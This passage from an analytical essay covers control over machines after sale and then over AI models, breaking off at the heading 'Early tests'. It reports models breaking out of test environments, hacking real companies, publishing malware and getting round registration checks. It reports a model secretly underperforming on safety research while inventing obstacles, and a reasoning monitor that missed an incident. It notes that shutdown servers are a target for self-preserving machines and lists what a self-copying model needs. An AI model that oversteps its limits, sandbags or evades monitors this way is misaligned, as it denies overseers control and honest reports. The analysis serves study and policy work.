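| Disables it remotely | Usually the ability to start | Until the command arrives |

Withholding spare parts is a slow way to control machines after sale. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support to Russian airlines, which flew mostly Western aircraft. The airlines stripped some planes to keep others flying and bought parts through intermediaries. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. In 2024 the airlines carried about as many passengers as in 2021. The earlier model of machine numbers predicts this effect of salvage and smuggling.

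Remote disabling is much faster, but cutting a machine's connection stops the command from reaching it. A machine that needs regular permission to run, such as a chip with an expiring licence, will instead stop working if it is disconnected for too long.

### Robots whose makers ran out of money

Moxie was a small $799 talking robot for children. Its maker, Embodied, designed it with autistic children in mind, according to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*. In December 2024 Embodied lost its funding and told customers it was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days.

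Nothing in the Moxie robots had broken, but they relied on AI in data centres for conversation. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains that every question a child asked cost their maker, Embodied, money for computing. Embodied later released an update that let a Moxie connect to OpenMoxie, a free program that owners could run at home. Owners had to install the update before Embodied's servers closed, so they still needed the company's cooperation to keep their robots working. OpenMoxie also relied on OpenAI's models for conversation, so owners had mostly exchanged one supplier for another.

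Robots that do more of their own computing are less vulnerable. The French company Aldebaran filed for insolvency in February 2025, having sold about 20,000 of its small Nao humanoids and 17,000 of the larger Pepper. *Aldebaran insolvency process* (heise online) reports that universities worried about their Peppers, which Aldebaran had stopped selling but still supported. RobotLAB, an independent company, then offered to take over the servicing (Francis, 2025, *RobotLAB pledges ‘zero disruption’ to servicing Aldebaran robots despite liquidation of business*).

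Soon afterwards the Chinese company Maxvision bought Aldebaran and planned to make the robots in China, according to heise online's *Pepper and Nao rescued*. Maxvision presumably also gained whatever control Aldebaran still had over its robots' software. Control after sale can therefore pass to a company in another country without the robots' owners having any say.

### Tractors in Chechnya and chip machines in Taiwan

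In the spring of 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. GPS equipment on the machines showed that some of them were moved more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked the machines remotely. This account comes from a CNN report that CTV News published as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The trade magazine Farm Equipment says that the dealer, Agrotek, locked them.

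CNN's account of the lock rests on one unnamed contact in Melitopol. The same contact said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and that the thieves could still sell the machines for parts. The consultants had a fair chance of succeeding. In 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that American farmers were buying unofficial Deere software from Ukraine to do their own repairs. In August 2022 a security researcher showed that he could take full control of a Deere tractor's display computer if he had physical access to it. A lock probably can't stop skilled people for long if they have the machine. But harvesters are useful for only a few weeks a year, so even a short delay can make them useless for a season.

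ASML's EUV lithography machines are the most valuable machines reported to have a remote off switch. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely disable its machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. The report, carried in the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, relied on anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The report is plausible, but ASML has not demonstrated the switch in public.

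Even without remote disabling, an invader might be unable to keep TSMC's chip factories running. EUV machines need ongoing maintenance (insideHPC, 2024), and Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said a military invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". He explained in 2022 that they depend on a constant supply of materials, spare parts and software diagnosis from abroad.

The experience of YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, is a partial test of Liu's claim. In October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC because of the new export controls. YMTC kept its factory running and was selling more advanced chips by 2025. However, its machines were less delicate than ASML's EUV machines, its own engineers knew them well, and it could buy some Chinese replacements. An invader who took over TSMC's factories without TSMC's engineers would have much more trouble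 keeping them running.

### The trains that would not start

In 2022 the Polish rail operator Koleje Dolnośląskie sent some of its Impuls trains to an independent workshop, SPS, for servicing. Afterwards the trains did not start, although their computers showed no error. The operator fined SPS about 2 million zloty (€462,000) and sent the trains back to their manufacturer, Newag, which got them running for an extra fee. According to Notes from Poland (2023), the operator concluded that SPS did not know how to service modern trains.

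Then trains that SPS had never touched also stopped working after standing in their sheds for ten days. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security experts, to examine the software. They reported that someone had deliberately programmed the trains to lock under certain conditions, including standing still for ten days or more, which usually meant that a train was in a workshop. When this condition began locking parked trains too, they said, new software locked trains at the locations of SPS and other rival workshops.

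Woźniak explains in *Newag admits* that Dragon Sector got most of the trains running without replacing any software. A train's controller keeps its program and its settings in different kinds of memory, and the locks often depended on a stored setting, which the engineers changed. They left the program alone because changing it would have required a new safety certificate before the train could legally carry passengers. They therefore could not fix a train whose lock depended on the date, and it still stopped working from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January.

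Newag denies programming the locks. Newag (2025) says that it cannot be responsible for faults caused by hackers' unauthorised interference, and that publishing instructions for accessing train controllers endangers passengers. Poland's computer emergency response team found Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy. Newag's lawsuit against SPS and members of Dragon Sector, for nearly 6 million zloty, also weakens its explanation. Newag had suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software, but it stated in the lawsuit that the experts had installed no modified software.

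The central issue in the lawsuit is copyright. Dragon Sector had to copy the program and convert it into a readable form to find the lock. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may do this to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that Dragon Sector corrected no error, since it changed only a setting. If courts accepted this argument, an owner could lose the right to investigate a lock because removing it took only a change of setting.

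Makers have an obvious financial motive for locks of this kind. Railway industry sources put the Polish market for servicing trains at about $200 million a year, according to Gizmodo. A hidden lock can also give a maker control that neither the owner nor a regulator knows about. In the Polish case, the operator spent months blaming its workshop for what looked like poor repairs.

### The right to repair

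A similar dispute in the United States concerns Deere's tractors. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, and two states sued Deere. They alleged that only Deere's dealers could get the full version of its repair software, which forced farmers to pay dealers for work that the farmers or a local mechanic could have done. Deere denied breaking the law. Since January 2024, Colorado has required makers of farm equipment to give owners and independent mechanics the parts, software, tools and manuals they need for repairs.

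The earlier model can show how much such laws matter. Suppose a machine breaks down f times a year, and repairers succeed in fixing a share p of the breakdowns. Machines that nobody can fix go out of use, so the removal rate is

d = f(1 − p)

In an invented example, if a machine breaks down twice a year and repairers fix 95% of breakdowns, d is 0.1 and the machine lasts ten years on average. If the maker withdraws its support and other repairers can fix only half, d rises to 1 and the average life falls to one year. But if a right-to-repair law has given independent workshops enough parts and knowledge to fix 90%, d is 0.2 and the average life is five years. A fairly small difference in the success of repairs can therefore make a large difference to how long the machines survive.

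The right to repair takes control of maintenance away from the maker and spreads it among thousands of workshops, which for farmers is the purpose of the law. But a maker who discovered something dangerous about a machine could not take it out of use by refusing to service it, because all the workshops would have to refuse too.

One compromise is to let owners repair a machine but not remove its limits. In a 2023 agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, Deere promised farmers better access to tools and manuals, but the agreement does not allow them to override safety features or emissions controls. This is sensible where a maker can keep the safety software separate from everything else. That can be hard, as it was with the Newag trains, where repairing the train meant opening the lock.

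### Who else can use the switch

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. It tested them inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says that the VDL bus could not receive software over the air. But Yutong could reach the battery and power controls on its bus through a Romanian SIM card, and could in theory use this access to stop the bus.

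Yutong rejected the finding. It said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they do not affect the systems that control the vehicle, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The test showed that Yutong had access but gave no sign that the company had misused it.

The buses were easy to protect because all outside contact went through one point, which Ruter could cut off by removing the SIM card, Bus-News reports. Ruter also began installing firewalls and a way to delay updates so that its staff can examine them first. It expects protecting buses to become harder as they gain more driver assistance and autonomy. A bus with a driver can run without the internet, but a driverless one may need a connection so that people can supervise it. In that case, cutting off the maker could also take the bus out of service.

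Reuters reported in May 2025 that solar power inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been switched off remotely from China in November 2024, apparently during a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Inverters turn the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, so disabling many at once could cause a blackout.

The United States acted on the same fear on 28 July 2026, when the FCC added foreign-made inverters and "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids and four-legged robots, to its Covered List, as it had done with drones. According to the FCC (2026), national-security agencies warned that foreign actors could use data from the robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". PBS News (2026) described the ban as aimed at China. Like the drone ban, this one covers only new models.

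The listing would also have stopped makers from updating robots already in use, but the FCC waived this effect the same day. FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows updates that protect consumers until at least 1 January 2029. According to Tom's Hardware, the FCC had extended similar waivers for drones and routers in May because blocking security fixes could make the devices easier to attack. The government therefore left open the update connection that worried it, since closing it would have exposed the robots to other attackers. If the FCC let the waiver end in 2029, it would itself be controlling the robots through maintenance, and they would probably keep working but become less secure.

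Intruders are a realistic threat to humanoids. Three researchers told a conference of the German hackers' association CCC that a flaw in one maker's cloud service had let them take over any internet-connected humanoid of a certain model. A switch that lets a maker disable every robot in an emergency is equally useful to a thief or hostile government that gains control of it. Requiring two organisations to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger, but it would also delay legitimate shutdowns.

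### DJI's no-fly zones

A maker can also use updates to remove limits. DJI began using geofencing in 2013. Its software compared a drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas, such as airports and prisons, and stopped the drone from entering them. In late 2015 DJI announced a "mandatory" update that would bring a new version to American and European customers, according to Fortune (2015).

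From 13 January 2025, another DJI update replaced the American no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can ignore. DJI said the system had always been voluntary and dated from a time when few drone rules existed, and that Remote ID now made enforcement easier. It also said the operator should bear the final responsibility. DJI had made the same change in several European countries a year earlier.

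DJI's argument is legally reasonable, but the company replaced a limit that prevented flights with a system that may help police find the pilot afterwards. No American rule required DJI to keep the limit. By then Congress had ordered a security assessment of DJI, so American airports had been relying for protection on a company their own government distrusted. A company that controls a product's updates can remove its built-in limits unless the law requires the company to keep them.

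### Machines that repair themselves

All these cases involve machines that need people to find faults, fit parts and install software. A robot that could diagnose and repair itself, or other robots, would need fewer technicians, so its maker would gain little by withdrawing them. But the robot would still need spare parts, and withholding them would work about as well as it did with Russia's airliners, or better if the part was as hard to replace as an advanced chip.

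Better repair could also determine whether a self-reproducing population grows. Suppose people have stopped making the machines, and each one builds 0.3 copies a year and breaks down twice a year. If half the breakdowns are repaired, the population halves in about a year. At 85% it stays level, and at 95% it doubles about every three and a half years. A government that monitored only the machines' factories would miss this change, because each machine would still build copies at the same rate.

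AI that was good at analysing software could also find and bypass hidden locks, as Dragon Sector did on the trains, so locks that rely on secrecy would be nearly useless. Signed software should be harder to defeat, because a machine can check a signature without containing the secret key used to make it, though a robot able to replace its own controller could fit one that skipped the check. A cloud service is harder to get around. Examining a Moxie would not have recovered its language model, because the model ran in the cloud. The machine would need a substitute small enough to run on its own computer, and such models are improving.

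A machine can also use its connection to the maker to attack the maker's systems. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes an experiment in which a security AI running on a humanoid mapped the manufacturer's cloud systems and prepared an attack on them. The researchers gave the AI this task, so the experiment is evidence of ability but doesn't show whether a robot's AI would try this unprompted. But the servers that send shutdown commands would be an obvious target for a machine trying to stay on.

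A shutdown would also need to reach nearly every machine. If a command missed 1% of an ordinary fleet, the remaining machines would gradually wear out, but a population that doubled every year would grow from that 1% back to its old size in under seven years. People would have to find the missed machines, which would tend to be offline or to have already removed the lock.

The maker could lose control if AI took over its maintenance work. An AI might read the machines' fault reports, write and sign the updates, and order the parts. Managers who wanted to end support for a dangerous model of machine would then have to rely on that AI to carry out the decision and report truthfully that it had. If the company had let its human technicians go, switching off the AI might also mean abandoning every other machine the company serviced, including some that hospitals or power companies depended on.

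People could keep the signing key and approve each update, much as Ruter plans to examine updates before they reach its buses. This would work only if they could understand the updates. Suppose the AI wrote 200 updates a week and a careful check of each took two hours. The company would need ten full-time reviewers and would be under constant pressure to speed up the checks.

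## Developers' decisions to build, test and release AI models

Most customers use the leading AI models over the internet, on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore update, restrict or withdraw a model for everyone at once. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back.

Training a model is equivalent to building a machine. A company can then deploy the model by releasing it to customers or using it internally. If the company decides not to release it, the model still exists, employees may still use it every day, and making another copy costs almost nothing.

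### Releases that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic still published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a model card without selling the model.

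Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations so that they could find the flaws in their own products before hackers did (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison thought the limited release was necessary, noting that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but was less sure that it was much more useful for finding them.

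The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to the website mythos.one, while trusted partners can use a version called Mythos 5 with some of these safeguards lifted. California similarly barred Waymo from freeways but allowed it on ordinary streets. But it is much easier to tell whether a car is on a freeway than whether someone asking about a software flaw wants to fix it or exploit it.

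In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By OpenAI's definition, a model with this ability can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached this level, added safeguards, and began releasing it in stages on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

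A few weeks later OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Jain also described high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

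The cancellation is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned product for safety reasons. But OpenAI probably lost little by it, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. Nobody has yet seen whether a leading developer would hold back a model if that meant falling a year behind its rivals.

AI companies decide for themselves whether to build, test and release their models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. AiNews notes in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Cruise, a self-driving car company, could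 not adjust its requirements in this way when California suspended its permits.

### What models did during testing

A decision about release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during testing. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability. The models had reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure what they could do. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that they compromised parts of that company's systems and of OpenAI's own research systems.

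The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. All four occurred in exercises built by another company, in which the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

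| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a stolen login to enter a security company's database |

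Mythos 5 tried to put its software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs are installed, but needed an email address to register. It tried to find money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

Anthropic first explained the incidents as operational failures, since the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. It revised this explanation after a longer investigation, in which it reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often, but behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the same computer output without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model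 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

This fault is serious, but narrower than a plan to escape. In each incident, one copy of Claude worked alone, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

Anthropic's usual tests before release had given no warning. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and only six of them had led to a break-in. Yet when Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions in about 30%. The behaviour had been rare because the situation that led to it was rare, so more runs of the ordinary tests would not have helped much. Testers had to design an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was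 real.

Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

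Better isolation would have prevented some of these incidents more easily than others. Anthropic thinks a properly closed connection would have been enough to prevent its four incidents, whereas OpenAI's models got past controls that were supposed to contain them. A model is also unusually hard to contain during a test of its hacking ability, because the testers remove many of its normal safeguards to find out what it can do.

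### Controls on training and internal use

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by pausing some training for two weeks. It paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August with stricter security. This was literally manufacture control, because the company stopped making a model, though only for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some of their work, but "neither is stopping".

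In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models now train without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports.

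A stop within 35 seconds is fast enough for almost any machine discussed so far, but someone or something has to notice the problem first. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). California's regulator learned within about 11 days what Cruise's taxi had done.

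Automatic monitors can shorten the delay, but they can also be misled. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of its three main incidents. Those that could block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that checked the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

OpenAI also now runs an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it before employees start using it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document the risks before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI doesn't think anyone can yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

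Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that legal safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests one way to do this. A developer would send an outside auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It would then have to wait a fixed time, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later, before using that model for anything except safety testing. The auditor could check the fingerprint without receiving the model itself, so the rule would not create another copy for someone to steal.

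The waiting period would give testers time to find faults before a model starts writing the company's software. It would not have prevented the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they happened during the kind of testing that the rule allows. The proposal would also let developers keep training the model while they waited, partly because banning this would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing.

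### How quickly rivals catch up

Withholding a model is useful only until someone else releases an equivalent. If a company withholds a model for h months and a rival publishes an equivalent open-weight model after L months, the public gets access to the model's capabilities after h or L months, whichever is shorter.

Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

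By these figures, Anthropic's two months with Mythos Preview were well within the time available. A year-long restriction would normally have gained only six or seven months. Mythos Preview may have been an exception because it was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If open-weight developers stayed six or seven months behind the trend, they would match Mythos Preview in about May or June 2027. Software makers could fix many flaws by then, but customers would still have to install the fixes.

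Once a comparable open-weight model appears, the safeguards on the original model become much less useful. A user who wants help with an attack can download the open-weight model and retrain it to remove any refusals its maker built in.

The gap also depends partly on what the leading companies release. Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so a company that holds back its best model deprives competitors of training material. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this point to counter the fear that American restraint would simply let China win. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced research to steal. Chip export rules may widen the gap further. These effects could allow more time than current figures suggest, but they would weaken as Chinese developers came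 to rely more on their own research.

### AI that helps build its successors

AI already does much of the work of making new AI. Unlike a copy, the new model can be more capable than the one that helped make it. Von Neumann's machine could also produce an improved descendant, but only if someone or something changed its description. AI researchers are trying to automate the search for useful changes.

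The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an evaluation organisation that had access to internal data at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

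A few days later, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing (November 2026) that it had reached its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on the progress it expected from future models rather than the progress observed from current ones.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

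These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The companies may differ, and the October report came before several of the Gemini releases. A company can also use AI for most of its programming without moving much faster if the work then has to wait for experiments to finish or for human decisions. METR's estimate is stronger evidence of acceleration than Kavukcuoglu's remark, but it covers only Anthropic.

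The 88% figure matters for control because the process needs human attention, which comes from outside it. For example, if staff can steer or contribute to 8,800 code changes a week, and 88% of changes need them, the company can make 10,000 changes a week.

| Share of changes that need a person | Most changes the same staff can support each week |
|---|---|
| 88% | 10,000 |
| 44% | 20,000 |
| 8.8% | 100,000 |

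If staff make 88% of the code changes, they could stop most of the work by refusing to do their part. If they make 8.8%, refusing would directly stop only that small share, though it could still stop everything if the company kept people in charge of a few essential steps, such as approving each new training run. A count of code changes cannot show whether the company has done this, because a corrected typo counts the same as a new training method.

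Faster progress also weakens rules that set fixed time periods. If models improve twice as fast, a 90-day wait before internal use delays as much new ability as a 180-day wait would have before. Testers also have more to examine in each new model in the same number of days.

Lifland and colleagues have suggested barring developers from using an AI model for AI research until at least nine months after they trained it. An improved model could then help build its successor only after nine months, so the cycle of improvement could not become much shorter than that. Another approach would limit the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable.

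elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer the limit on computing power, because it would slow research immediately. They think the delay has longer-term advantages and that the best policy would combine the two. Either rule would need inspectors inside the company, since outsiders cannot easily see which model helped with an experiment or what a data centre was computing.

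### Poorer work on safety research

Human approval gives less control if AI does some jobs badly without telling anyone. OpenAI found a case of this with GPT-6 Astra. Employees had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during certain safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable.

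*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that a model completed about 10% of graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capability research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. The gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI could not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

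If the same difference held across a company's research, the company would need about 1.6 times as much AI labour to make the same progress on safety. It might never notice, because it would see only that safety research was going slowly and could easily attribute this to the difficulty of the subject. Over several generations, each model could help make its successor more capable, while the methods for controlling these models improved more slowly.

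The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, some of which was unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The experiment doesn't show that Astra was trying to protect future models from human control. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. It would also have left people in control, because they could have changed the task or given it to someone else, which they can't do if the model appears to be trying.

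Two months earlier, OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model to date, and it had evidence for this. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra was much better than Sol at respecting limits on hacking, but worse at doing safety research honestly. A company that used the hacking test to choose a model for AI research would have picked Astra without detecting this fault.

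Comparing a model's performance on matched tasks is a useful defence, since a large difference is hard to explain innocently. The comparison works best when the two tasks require nearly the same skills. But some safety research has no close counterpart, and a capable model might recognise the comparison and do equally well on both tasks while someone was measuring. For important work, people would still need to check the results themselves or have an AI with a different training history check them, since it might not share the fault.

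### Who can bind the developers

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They include giving outside evaluators employee-like access within the companies, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without needing people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

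A company that wants to slow down has a good reason to ask for a law, because a law would also restrain its competitors. But asking for a law requires much less sacrifice than pausing, and a company can support legislation in general while opposing any bill that would seriously constrain it.

Some laws already bind AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers and order them to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit both the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Neither law requires developers to get a permit before training a model or using it internally, whereas California requires Waymo to get one before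 carrying passengers.

The most prominent American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are ready.

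Outside auditors would be an improvement, because most of what people know about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came from the companies themselves. But the Accord gives no official the power to halt a training run, and a company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Federal law against deceptive business practices might apply to a broken public promise, though only after the fact. The standards due in January will matter much more if they cover both training and the internal use that concerns Toh.

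More countries back the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but it has no more legal force. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A safety group criticised it as weak (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). Shared warnings could still be useful, since Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one.

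The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than either agreement. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would be the strictest form of manufacture control because it would apply to building a model whether or not anyone planned to release it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it becomes law before then.

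Reason (November 2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, objects that Sanders' bill would make existing systems illegal. This is a strong objection if the aim is to prevent only future superintelligence. Supporters of a pause could answer that a ban has to begin with precursors, because it might be too late to enforce one by the time everyone agreed that a system was superintelligent. An American ban would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, though perhaps more slowly if they had fewer American models to learn from.

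In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, would be a priority in the next Congress. Legislators would have to decide how much help from AI to allow. AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, so a ban on any AI involvement would stop work that is now routine. If the law only required some human involvement, a company could easily comply by having an employee approve every change without reading it.

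## AI software that copies itself onto existing computers

A law against training new models would do nothing about copies of models that already exist. Ending chip production would not stop these copies quickly either, because they can run on computers already in use. Those computers belong to millions of owners, who may not notice a copy running.

Controlling manufacture comes too late to stop software from copying itself onto computers that already exist. People would instead have to keep the weights secret, secure the computers, or find the copies after they spread.

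### What a copy needs

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. RepliBench divides copying into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on a computer, and staying there for a long time. The table separates the resources into computers, access and money.

| What a copy needs | Who could withhold it | Main weakness |
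|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, if nobody else has them | Anyone can download an open-weight model |
| A computer able to run them | Cloud companies and other owners | Small models run on cheap devices |
| Access to that computer | Its owner, by fixing flaws and setting passwords | Many owners never update their devices |
| Money for renting computers | Banks, and cloud companies that check their customers' identity | A program that breaks into computers pays no rent |
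| Persistence, so that the copy keeps running | Owners, internet providers and security companies | They must find every copy |

Every item except money is essential, so withholding any one of them from every copy would be enough to stop the software from copying itself. One company can do this for a closed model by guarding the weights, but for an open-weight model, the owners of all the computers that could run it would have to keep it off their machines.

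### Early tests

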